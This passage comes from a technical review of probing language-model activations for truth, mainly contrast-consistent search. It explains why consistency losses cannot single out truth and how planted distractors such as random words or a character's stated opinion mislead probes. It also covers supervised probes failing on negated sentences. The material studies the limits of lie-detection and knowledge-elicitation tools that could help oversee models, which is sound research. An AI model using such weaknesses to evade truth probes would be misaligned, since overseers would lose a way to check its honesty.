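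He then tried removing a single direction, the difference between the average activation of true texts and that of false texts. If d is this difference scaled to length 1, each activation x becomes

x − (d · x) d

After this change, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Removing the first CCS direction from UnifiedQA had lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

Each of 20 separate directions can reveal the answer even though removing one other direction hides it completely. For example, suppose all true texts lie near the point (1, 1) and all false texts near (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates them, and so does a probe that uses only the second. The second probe still works after the first coordinate is removed. But the difference between the two groups' averages points along (1, 1), and removing that direction moves both groups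 to (0, 0), where no probe can tell them apart.

In a comment on the post, Alex Mennen describes the general case, in which many coordinates each contain the same signal plus a little independent noise. Each coordinate is then a good probe, and their average contains nearly all the information. A probe can therefore be good without being close to the difference of the averages. Twenty perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of 0.22 with that difference, which is enough for an accurate probe if little else varies along the probe's direction.

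Removing the difference between the averages usually makes linear probes fail because the true and false texts then have the same average along every direction, but there are exceptions. For example, if 90% of true texts lie at +1 along some direction and 10% at −9, while 90% of false texts lie at −1 and 10% at +9, both averages are zero, but a threshold at zero still classifies 90% of the texts correctly. Another commenter reproduced Roger's ablation result on artificial data, and Roger agreed that the result isn't specific to neural networks.

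Burns replied that the 20 probes may not be 20 different features. If the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, many different planes can pass between them and all sort the texts the same way. He cares mainly about whether the probes give different answers. They can't differ on many of the questions Roger tested, because two probes that score 92% and 91% must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 83% of them.

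Burns also took the ablation result as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like feature, which seems too strong. Suppose the first coordinate in the small example encodes truth and the second encodes what most people believe. If the two agree on every question in the dataset, the activations look exactly as described above, and removing one direction makes both probes fail. Yet the probes would give opposite answers wherever most people are wrong. High accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions can't rule out this possibility.

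A better test is to run several probes from recursive CCS on the questions of interest. If they agree, the choice between them makes little practical difference. If they disagree, the consistency rule isn't enough to determine the answer, and choosing a probe requires some other reason.

Burns accepted that the ordinary CCS direction is unsuitable for experiments that remove or change a model's truth feature. He suggested using the CCS answers to divide the texts into two groups, then taking the difference between the groups' averages. This would require no labels, but Roger's post doesn't test it.

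### Polarity-Aware CCS

Another consistency check uses two opposed statements instead of one question. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired harmful statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", with safe ones, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, giving four texts per pair, and trained an ordinary CCS probe on them. Their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, then tests whether the four outputs are consistent with one another.

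Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the outputs for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ those for the harmful statement. Agreeing with the safe statement should get about the same output as rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ to h⁺. The first metric, Polar Consistency, is

PC = ½ [(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

The part in brackets measures how far the outputs are from matching. The two signs are the same if the probe prefers the same statement under "Yes" and "No", and they make the result negative if it doesn't. A good value is positive and close to zero. The second metric, the Contradiction Index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

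CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

The first four rows below are examples from the paper, and the last is a probe that ignores its input.

| Pattern | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Prefers the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
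| No clear pattern | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Constant output | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |

The constant probe has nearly perfect scores on both metrics, so one also has to check how accurately a probe separates safe statements from harmful ones. Sadiekh and colleagues say that all three numbers are necessary. The first two rows are also less different than they look, because reversing the probe's sign turns each output p into 1 − p, which makes the first pattern very close to the second. Since the CCS loss doesn't determine the sign, the second pattern is not evidence that a model believes harmful claims.

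Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Nine were small BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-style models, three were versions of Llama 3 8B, and four were versions of Gemma 2. One dataset had 622 pairs that mixed rephrasings with negations, and another had 625 pairs based on the word "not". A control version of the second dataset replaced "not" with the meaningless marker "ttt", as in "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles".

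In the large models, probes reached at least 62.5% accuracy at 52% of layers and at least 75% at 28% of layers, across the two main datasets. In the small models, the figures were 19% and 1.6%. The comparison of datasets used only results above 62.5% accuracy. In the large models, switching between the two main datasets changed PC by 0.03 and CI by 0.07 on average, whereas replacing "not" with the marker changed them by 0.27 and 0.32. Other replacements, such as "moo" and "432", also lowered accuracy in models that had separated the statements well. Instruction-tuned models generally had higher accuracy and better scores on both metrics than their base versions.

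The control is good evidence that the larger models' activations reflect how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. A probe could not have separated harmful from safe statements by the presence of "not" alone, because the word appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones. By contrast, the PC and CI of a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on hate speech stayed fairly stable when the marker replaced "not", as one would expect if its probe relied partly on other words.

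But a probe that responds correctly to "not" may still be tracking harmfulness. Removing "not" from "Women are not suited for leadership roles" removes both the insult and the false claim, so a probe for insults would fail the control just as a probe for truth would. The improvement with instruction tuning is similarly ambiguous, because such training often teaches models to reject offensive statements.

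Many of the pairs also don't meet the conditions for the sum-to-one rule. "Men should not show vulnerability" is a value judgement, and its partner, "Men can show vulnerability and be respected", isn't its negation. When the statements make factual claims, the safe one is usually true and the harmful one false, so truth and social acceptability coincide. Separating them would require pairs in which the inoffensive statement is false, such as "Vaccines never cause side effects" and "Vaccines sometimes cause side effects".

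## Ruling out other features that obey the same rule

A probe can give consistent answers on new pairs, and the same answers from different random starts, while tracking something other than truth. The COPA probe did both but sorted options into pleasant and unpleasant ones. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss can't exclude such features. They then wrote prompts that led probes to find these features.

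### Two theorems about the loss

According to the first theorem, every way of sorting the questions into two groups has a probe with zero loss. Let h(q) be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, by any rule at all, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe with the outputs

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

Then, for every pair,

consistency loss = (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0

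confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The averaged prediction is ½ (h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h, so the probe answers "Yes" exactly where h is 1, which completes the proof. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose h, and all of them have the same loss as the truth.

The second theorem extends this to probes whose loss isn't zero. For any fitted probe and any answer key, there is another probe that matches the whole key and has the same loss. It keeps the original outputs wherever the original answer matches the key, and replaces each output p with 1 − p everywhere else. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. The loss is the same because both pairs have a sum 0.1 away from 1 and a most extreme output 0.2 away from 0 or 1, but the averaged prediction changes from 0.75 to 0.25.

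This works only with the symmetric confidence loss, because the original loss differs between the two pairs of outputs, at 0.09 for the first and 0.04 for the second. It also fails for exact ties, since reversing an average of 0.5 leaves it at 0.5. The sign problem is the special case in which every pair is reversed.

Neither theorem involves the activations. A CCS probe is linear, so it may be unable to reverse its outputs on a chosen set of questions. The theorems also don't show that training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that any success of CCS must depend on which features training happens to favour, since the loss itself is no reason to expect the probe to find truth. They also think the burden of proof is on people who expect linear probes to find knowledge and not many other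 things as well, because nobody has shown that they should.

A linear probe can fit an arbitrary set of answers if it has more weights than training texts. Testing on held-out pairs will detect a probe fitted to random answers, because it won't generalize to new questions. But this test can't rule out a feature that the model encodes along some direction and that has opposite values in the two texts of a pair.

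### Four questions and a distractor

A small example shows what happens when there is such a feature. Suppose activations have only three coordinates and there are four questions. Let t = (1, 1, −1, −1) record whether the correct answer is "Yes" (1) or "No" (−1), and let h = (1, −1, 1, −1) be an unrelated feature of the questions. Let c = (3, −3, −3, 3) be content that both texts share, such as the topic. The activations are

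x± = (±t, ±2h, c)

with the plus signs for the "Yes" text and the minus signs for the "No" text:

| Question | "Yes" text | "No" text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 3) | (−1, −2, 3) |
| 2 | (1, −2, −3) | (−1, 2, −3) |
| 3 | (−1, 2, −3) | (1, −2, −3) |
| 4 | (−1, −2, 3) | (1, 2, 3) |

Every coordinate already averages zero within each group, so centring changes nothing. A probe of length 1 along the truth axis outputs σ(1) = 0.731 for one text of each pair and σ(−1) = 0.269 for the other. These sum to one, and the confidence loss is 0.269² = 0.072. Along the axis for h, the probe outputs 0.881 and 0.119, which also sum to one, and the confidence loss is only 0.014. Along the axis for shared content, it gives both texts the same output, either 0.953 or 0.047, so the sum is 0.905 away from one either way.

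| Axis | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Variance of the paired differences | Accuracy on truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0.072 | 4 | 100% |
| Unrelated feature h | 0 | 0.014 | 16 | 50% |
| Shared content | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0 | no answer, as the texts tie |

The consistency loss excludes the shared content but is the same for truth and h. PCA finds h because the values of h are twice as large as those of truth, so the probe gets only questions 1 and 4 right. Flipping the sign doesn't help, since the probe would then get only questions 2 and 3 right.

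CCS can converge to either truth or h, because both axes are local minima of the loss among probes of length 1 that ignore the shared content. The ridge between them lies about 27 degrees from the truth axis, where the probe gives truth twice as much weight as h. A search that starts on the truth side of the ridge converges to truth, and any other converges to h. About 30% of random starts would therefore find truth, so on a dataset like this CCS would look excellent on some runs and useless on others.

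### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in three real models. These were Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and T5 and T5-FLAN-XXL, with 11 billion each. T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts the paired differences into two clusters, and fitted each method from 50 random seeds. They used logistic regression as the ceiling but scored it on its own training data, so the ceiling may be somewhat too high.

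The simplest test added a random word to the end of IMDB film review prompts, after the label "positive" or "negative". Half of the reviews got "Banana" and half got "Shed", with the same word in both texts of a pair. Without these words, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately from Chinchilla's activations. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA, k-means and a substantial number of CCS runs instead predicted which word had been added, some of the CCS runs with 100% accuracy. The CCS runs formed two groups, although they differed only in their random starting weights.

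The effect varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of an encyclopedia text, PCA and k-means still found the right answer in Chinchilla, because the correct choice remained the most prominent contrast. CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the random word. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, though some of its CCS runs still found the random words.

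Examples in real datasets rarely end in "Banana", so the next test used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, showed the review, stated her randomly assigned opinion that it was positive or negative, and then asked for the model's own view. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, whichever layer the activations came from. This time the CCS runs didn't split into two groups. Stating her opinion once was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5, but in T5-FLAN-XXL it took several repetitions, such as "She says it's clearly positive."

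The probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion is the same as the word in the label, as Farquhar and colleagues mention. This feature also has opposite values in the two texts of a pair. It is a simpler explanation than that the probe found Alice's beliefs, because it requires no representation of Alice.

A third experiment removed this possibility by never stating Alice's opinion on the text being classified. The prompt showed her classifying three DBpedia texts. The modified version explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company", and it showed her getting the companies wrong on purpose. Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues set each probe's sign using only the other topics, so a probe that followed Alice would do well on those topics and score close to zero on companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla showed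 this pattern. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on companies, although a plot of the activations showed separate clusters for companies and other topics.

This result has been the hardest to reproduce. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with three smaller models, and no CCS probe on Mistral-7B picked up Alice's bias. PCA on the same model answered 100% of the company questions correctly. The prompt did affect the model's output, however. When asked to continue with Alice's choice, Mistral-7B picked the correct topic for 39% of companies, down from 96% with the unbiased prompt. The probes therefore matched the correct answer while the model's output followed Alice, as CCS was designed to do. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the larger Chinchilla represents Alice's opinion more prominently. If so, CCS would work less well on larger models in this respect, but comparing two models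 isn't enough to establish that.

### Prompt wording and agreement between methods

Farquhar and colleagues also tried prompts without any planted distractor. They asked the models whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true or false. Two longer prompts added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, and one of these addressed the instruction to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt, and both longer prompts improved it, especially for PCA and k-means. The other two models showed a less clear pattern.

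Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions, and that there is no principled way to choose the prompt. Making the task clearer may explain part of the instruction's effect, since a question about a proverb or a superstition has a different answer if one takes it literally, but supervised results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. Laurito and colleagues ran the same comparison on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims. Supervised logistic regression on Mistral-7B scored 81% with all three prompts, while PCA scored 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with either of the others. So the information was equally available each time, and the instruction mainly changed how prominent it was. They also repeated the test on TruthfulQA, but found many of its questions ambiguous and the results too variable to interpret.

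The last experiment compared the answers of CCS and PCA. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this calculation predicts. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect, since in their view PCA does not use it.

That conclusion is too strong, because PCA on differences also has a consistency term. Two unrelated methods would also agree more than independence predicts if some questions were easier than others. The agreement does suggest that a feature prominent enough to lead one method to the wrong direction will often do the same to the other.

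Anyone with a fitted method can also use these experiments as a check, by planting a known distractor in half of the prompts, refitting the probe and seeing whether its answers follow the distractor. If they do, the method is vulnerable on that kind of data, although the probe fitted to the clean prompts may still be a good one. If they don't, the probe may still be following a stronger distractor that nobody has noticed. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose questions happen to begin with either "What" or "Why".

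### How a word in both texts can obey the rule

The random-word result seems impossible at first, because "banana" comes at the end of both texts in a pair. A probe that detected the word would give both texts the same output, which would break the sum-to-one rule. The word should therefore mislead the probe no more than the shared content does in the four-question example.

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, recounts raising doubts about the results in the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's coauthors, replied that the probe detects an exclusive or (XOR) rather than the word alone. An XOR is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, in this case that the text ends in "Banana" or that its label is "negative".

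| End of the text | Ends in "Banana" | Label is "negative" | Exactly one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probe gives the positive text 1 and the negative text 0 in a "Banana" pair, and the reverse in a "Shed" pair. The two values in each pair sum to one, and the averaged prediction is 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed". This is the probe from the first theorem, with the word as h. Centring doesn't remove this feature, because half of the positive texts and half of the negative texts have a 1, and the rest have a 0.

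Truth also depends on a combination of the label with a feature of the question. For example, a statement about a review's tone is true if the label matches the tone. Shah pointed out that this makes the problem hard to fix with more normalisation, because removing every combination that involves the label would remove the feature that CCS is meant to find.

The explanation works only if the model represents the combination along its own direction. The four texts in the table lie at the corners of a square, with the word on one axis and the label on the other. The combination groups diagonally opposite corners together, so no straight line can separate the two groups. Marks found it very implausible that a model would devote a direction to something so pointless, and ran experiments to prove Shah wrong.

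Marks used LLaMA-2-13B and the statements about cities from his work with Tegmark, half of them affirmative and half with "not". He put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of others, and trained linear probes on the activations at the full stop. A probe could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. He got similar results for every combination he tried, including one with "banana" and "shed" after random text. He also centred the affirmative and negated statements separately, much as CCS centres its "Yes" and "No" texts. Probes could then no longer detect "not", but they could still detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. He concluded that Shah had been right.

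As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect the individual words, but they reached at most 75% accuracy on the combination. A probe that only detected whether at least one of the words was present would score the same, since it would be right in three of the four cases. So something the model learns in training must produce the combinations, rather than just passing text through a large network. However, a commenter who tried a similar test on another model, combining "Alice" with the tone of Amazon reviews, reported preliminary results of at most 75%.

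The combinations also accounted for little of the variance. "Not" lined up with the direction of greatest variance and "Alice" with the third, while their combination became visible only from about the sixth onwards. Such weak combinations can still matter, because CCS and PCA remove the features that would otherwise outweigh them. Centring takes out the label, and anything that is the same in both texts cancels in the paired difference. The remaining features are mostly combinations with the label, and a weak one can easily be the largest of those.

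Nobody has established why models encode such combinations. Shah suggested that they are useful because, with directions for two features and for their exclusive or, later layers can compute any yes–no function of the two features as a weighted sum. Another suggestion in the comments was that a model represents each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and that a probe can detect even a small difference if it is systematic. Marks leaned towards the idea that a probe can add up weak signals from many other features, but said he was still confused.

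### Cluster normalisation

If the trace of the label differs between "Banana" and "Shed" texts, one remedy is to centre the two kinds of text separately. In practice, though, the distractors aren't known in advance. Cluster normalisation therefore averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out truth, then clusters these averages and normalises each cluster separately. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters automatically, with a minimum cluster size of five. For Mistral-7B, they used activations from layer 24. They tested the probes on new pairs with ordinary normalisation, because new questions may not belong to any of the clusters.

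In the four-question example, clustering helps if it groups the questions by h. The averages of the pairs are (0, 0, c), so clustering would put questions 1 and 4 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other. Each group then contains both values of h, so centring doesn't remove h and the method fails. Now suppose both texts of each pair also have a fourth coordinate equal to 20h, as they might if h were a word at the end of the prompt. This coordinate dominates the averages, so clustering puts questions 1 and 3 in one group and 2 and 4 in the other. In the first group, both "Yes" texts have a value of 2 on the axis for h, so subtracting their average leaves 0. Their values on the truth axis are 1 and −1, which centring doesn't change. Centring also removes h from the second group, so PCA picks truth.

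The method can remove a distractor only if it is detectable in both texts. Small clusters are also risky. In a cluster of five questions, there is a one in 16 chance that all the correct answers are the same, in which case centring erases truth from that cluster. The method also doesn't remove features that combine the distractor with truth, such as one that marks true texts as 1 after "Banana" and as 0 after "Shed".

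These are the average accuracies for Mistral-7B, in percent:

| Test | PCA, ordinary | PCA, clustered | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clustered | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Reviews with Alice's stated opinion | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, literal prompt | 79 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 81 |
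| CommonClaim, professor prompt | 79 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 81 |

Clustering helped a great deal with the random words, as expected for a distractor that appears explicitly in both texts. With Alice's stated opinion, clustering raised CCS's accuracy by 21 points but hardly affected PCA's. Laurito and colleagues found the opinion less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had. Across the six models they tested, clustered probes usually did better than ordinary ones, but did worse on Phi-2 in the opinion test.

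For comparison, Mistral-7B's own answers were 86% accurate on the reviews without random words. Clustering therefore recovered much of the accuracy lost to the random words, but asking the model with a clean prompt would have been more accurate. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, the model's own answers were 59% accurate, compared with 77% for the clustered CCS probes.

Clustering doesn't help with the prompt wording, and Laurito and colleagues say it can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it attributes to someone else. If Alice believes a claim, she rejects its negation, so a feature for her beliefs has opposite values in the two texts of a pair, just as truth does. Both features cancel out in the averages, so centring removes neither. In the anti-capitalist example, clustering could at best separate companies from other topics. Among the companies, Alice's answers are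 exactly the reverse of the correct ones, so the same direction fits both, with only the sign reversed.

### How many truth-like features are there?

Burns responded to such problems in a December 2022 post. He argued that only a few other features will obey the rule, so one could list them all and work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that language models can represent a very large number of features, and that other people's beliefs are among the most useful for predicting text. It would help a model trained on the internet to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as various superstitions.

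In their post, Farquhar and colleagues apply this to future systems. A very capable system might represent the beliefs of other capable systems, including one nearly identical to itself that is wrong on the point in question. They don't think this is far-fetched, because imagining being wrong about something is an ordinary part of reasoning. Some of these features might also appear only with particular prompts, which would make it hard to list them all.

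The exclusive-or results also support the view that many features obey the rule. If a model encodes 1,000 yes-no features of questions and combines each with the label by exclusive-or, all 1,000 combinations obey it. But Shah himself expects most of these combinations to be much weaker than the basic features, so a search may never find them. Roger's 20 perpendicular probes provide less support, since nearly all of them may track the same thing.

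There is less evidence for the claim about beliefs. The result for Alice's stated opinion could come from matching words, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result for her implied opinion in smaller models. Farquhar and colleagues also wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and looked for probes that had learned those beliefs, but the probes they got were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Bugs in the code, a model that was too weak and poor generalisation between datasets could all explain this. Most of the team still gave their hypothesis a probability of 90–95%, so their confidence must come largely from the conceptual argument.

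A commenter questioned the use of Chinchilla, arguing that a model trained only to predict human text has no knowledge of its own apart from the people it imitates, so there was nothing else for a probe to find. Farquhar replied that they had used Chinchilla for practical reasons, and agreed that the lack of models with further training was a significant limitation. He didn't expect this limitation to change the conceptual points, since models with further training would presumably also simulate other people's knowledge.

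The exact number of candidate features may matter less than both sides suggest. A long list can be narrowed down quickly with questions whose answers somebody knows. But some candidates, such as truth and "what experts believe", may differ only on questions whose answers nobody knows, so even two candidates could be impossible to tell apart. Burns's approach therefore needs a way to recognise the right feature, as well as a short list.

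Farquhar and colleagues think it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others. They tried to find a way to search for that difference and failed. They name three things that would make them substantially more optimistic:

- evidence from a model's internal workings that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
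- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found

Without any of these, they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency methods in general. They expect that adding further rules of logic would exclude trivial distractors such as "Banana" and "Shed", but a simulated speaker who reasons well would obey those rules too.

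## Testing the probe on negated sentences and other logical relations

The consistency rule can't identify truth by itself, but it can show when a probe fails to track it. If a probe scores both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" as true, it isn't tracking truth or anyone's coherent opinion. Consistency is therefore a useful test for any truth probe, including one trained with labels. The usual test is to train the probe on affirmative statements and then check whether it ranks true negated statements above false ones.

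### Supervised probes on negated facts

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran this test on LLaMA 30b, Meta's 33-billion-parameter model. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses small neural networks as probes rather than single directions. The data were labelled statements about animals, capitals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained on six topics, tested on the seventh, and kept the best of ten probes. Accuracy on the unseen topic ranged from 69% to 97%, which looks like good evidence of a general truth feature.

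They then negated some of the statements about facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, extra training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, extra training |
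|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81 | 37 | 60 | 74 | 43 | 60 |
| 56 | 82 | 37 | 57 | 77 | 46 | 63 |
| 60 | 83 | 41 | 53 | 72 | 56 | 57 |

Without extra training, five of the six results on negated statements are below 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would misclassify the negation of every fact it had classified correctly, and vice versa, so at layer 52 it would score 19% on the negated facts. The actual score is 37%, which is what a probe would get if it ignored "not" in about 70% of the statements and handled it correctly in the rest.

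The extra training added the affirmative versions of the test statements and labelled negations from the other topic. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements, rather than a representation of truth itself.

The result with extra training is weaker evidence than it seems. The training data included 550 negated company statements and roughly 16,000 affirmative statements, so only about 3% of it was negated. Adding the affirmative versions may also have made the test harder, because "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" closely resembles a sentence the probe had learned to classify as true.

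Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS and found that it too failed to generalise to negated statements, even when its training data included negations. They agree with Farquhar and colleagues that too many candidates satisfy a coherence rule.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is universal*, give a different diagnosis. They argue that models do represent truth in both kinds of sentence, but that a probe trained only on affirmative ones picks up a mixture of two directions. In their account, the activation for a statement is approximately

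a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity. The number τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, which points towards "true" in both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points towards "true" in affirmative sentences and towards "false" in negated ones.

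An example with four sentences, leaving out μ, shows the effect. Suppose t_G and t_P are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2. The probe's direction is the average activation for true sentences minus the average for false ones, rescaled here to keep the numbers simple.

| Sentence | True? | Position along t_G | Position along t_P | Score, trained on affirmative sentences | Score, trained on all four |
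|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is in Spain. | no | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Spain. | yes | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two directions always agree in the affirmative sentences, so the probe cannot distinguish them and uses both, in the proportion 1 to 2. For "not in Spain", t_G contributes 1 × 1 and t_P contributes 2 × −2, which gives −3. The probe therefore classifies this true sentence as false, and it classifies the false sentence "not in France" as true. Training on all four sentences cancels t_P and leaves only t_G.

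The values in the t_P column are high whenever the sentence names the right country for the city, with or without "not". A model could have such a feature just from having learned to associate Paris with France.

In general, the affirmative-only probe points along t_G + t_P, and a true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P from its average. Their dot product is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

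so the probe reverses if t_P is longer than t_G and stays correct, with smaller gaps, if t_P is shorter. This is exact for a probe based on averages. Logistic regression also takes the noise along each direction into account, so its tipping point can be different.

The formula also suggests why a few negations in the training data don't help much. If a share s of the training statements is negated, and the affirmative and negated statements are each half true and half false, the probe points along t_G + (1 − 2s) t_P. In the example, it misclassifies negated sentences until s reaches 37.5%. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were nonlinear and could in principle have learned to treat negated sentences separately, but negated sentences made up about 3% of their training data, which is a small share to learn that from.

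A classifier based on this account distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. The second figure may not extend to role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-authored, found that many of eight earlier probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs.

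### What this means for contrast pairs

If the two-direction account is right, pairing sentences with their negations gives CCS an advantage over a supervised probe trained only on affirmative sentences. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have opposite values along t_G but the same value along t_P. CCS and PCA therefore rule out t_P, along with any other content the two sentences share. Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue method recovers the same pair of directions.

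Pairs that end in "Yes" and "No" don't have this advantage if all the questions are affirmative, because the two directions then agree in every text. Including negated questions, such as "Is Paris not in Spain?", fixes this, though people don't always agree on what "Yes" means in answer to such questions.

Levinstein and Herrmann's result for CCS shows that excluding one misleading feature isn't enough. The general direction may have been weak in LLaMA 30b, or another feature with opposite values in the two texts may have been stronger. The two-direction formula describes only how truth and polarity affect the activations, not the effects of other differences between two sentences.

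### Probes on eight Llama models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, by Bao and colleagues, attributes such failures to the model rather than the probe. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions of the same statements. The topics were animal classes, cities, chemical element symbols, scientific facts, inventors' home countries, and Spanish vocabulary.

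They tried three linear probes (logistic regression, the difference between averages, and a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between the two groups) and a small neural network. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
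| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Differences between the four kinds of probe became negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards. Mistral-7B, from another developer, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that simple probes are good enough to find a consistent representation when a model has one.

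A probe with an AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success here but be useless in practice. If each topic were equally likely to score above or below 0.5, four or more of the six would succeed about a third of the time, so the middle rows of the table are weak evidence of generalisation. All six would fail only once in 64 cases, so the smallest models seem to have a systematic tendency to reverse, as the two-direction account predicts when t_P is longer than t_G.

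The choice of layer may also have helped the larger models. Bao and colleagues picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They calculated this on affirmative, negated and compound statements together, which favours layers that represent truth similarly in all three. It also uses labels for the negated statements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they used layer 13, while Poulis and colleagues found that city probes reversed on negated statements in layers 4 to 10 of the same model. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on the layer. In Llama-2-7B, only the Spanish vocabulary had a clear best layer, so it is harder to know whether another layer would have done better.

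Bao and colleagues left out the classifier from *Truth is universal*, reasoning that the affirmative and general directions come closer together in more capable models. In the formula, this means t_P becomes small relative to t_G. They also found that the classifier's outputs resembled those of the difference-of-averages probe on BoolQ, the dataset of yes–no questions.

### Does the model matter more than the probe?

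The Llama models differ in size, training data and generation, so comparing them can't settle this. A cleaner test keeps the architecture and starting weights the same and changes only the later training. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the same models after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations.

Laubrock used 748 pairs of negated statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. The prompt asked the model whether a statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," was true or false. Laubrock compared three ways of getting an answer: a probe trained on negated statements, a probe trained on simple affirmative ones, and the model's preference between "True" and "False". The probes read the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network.

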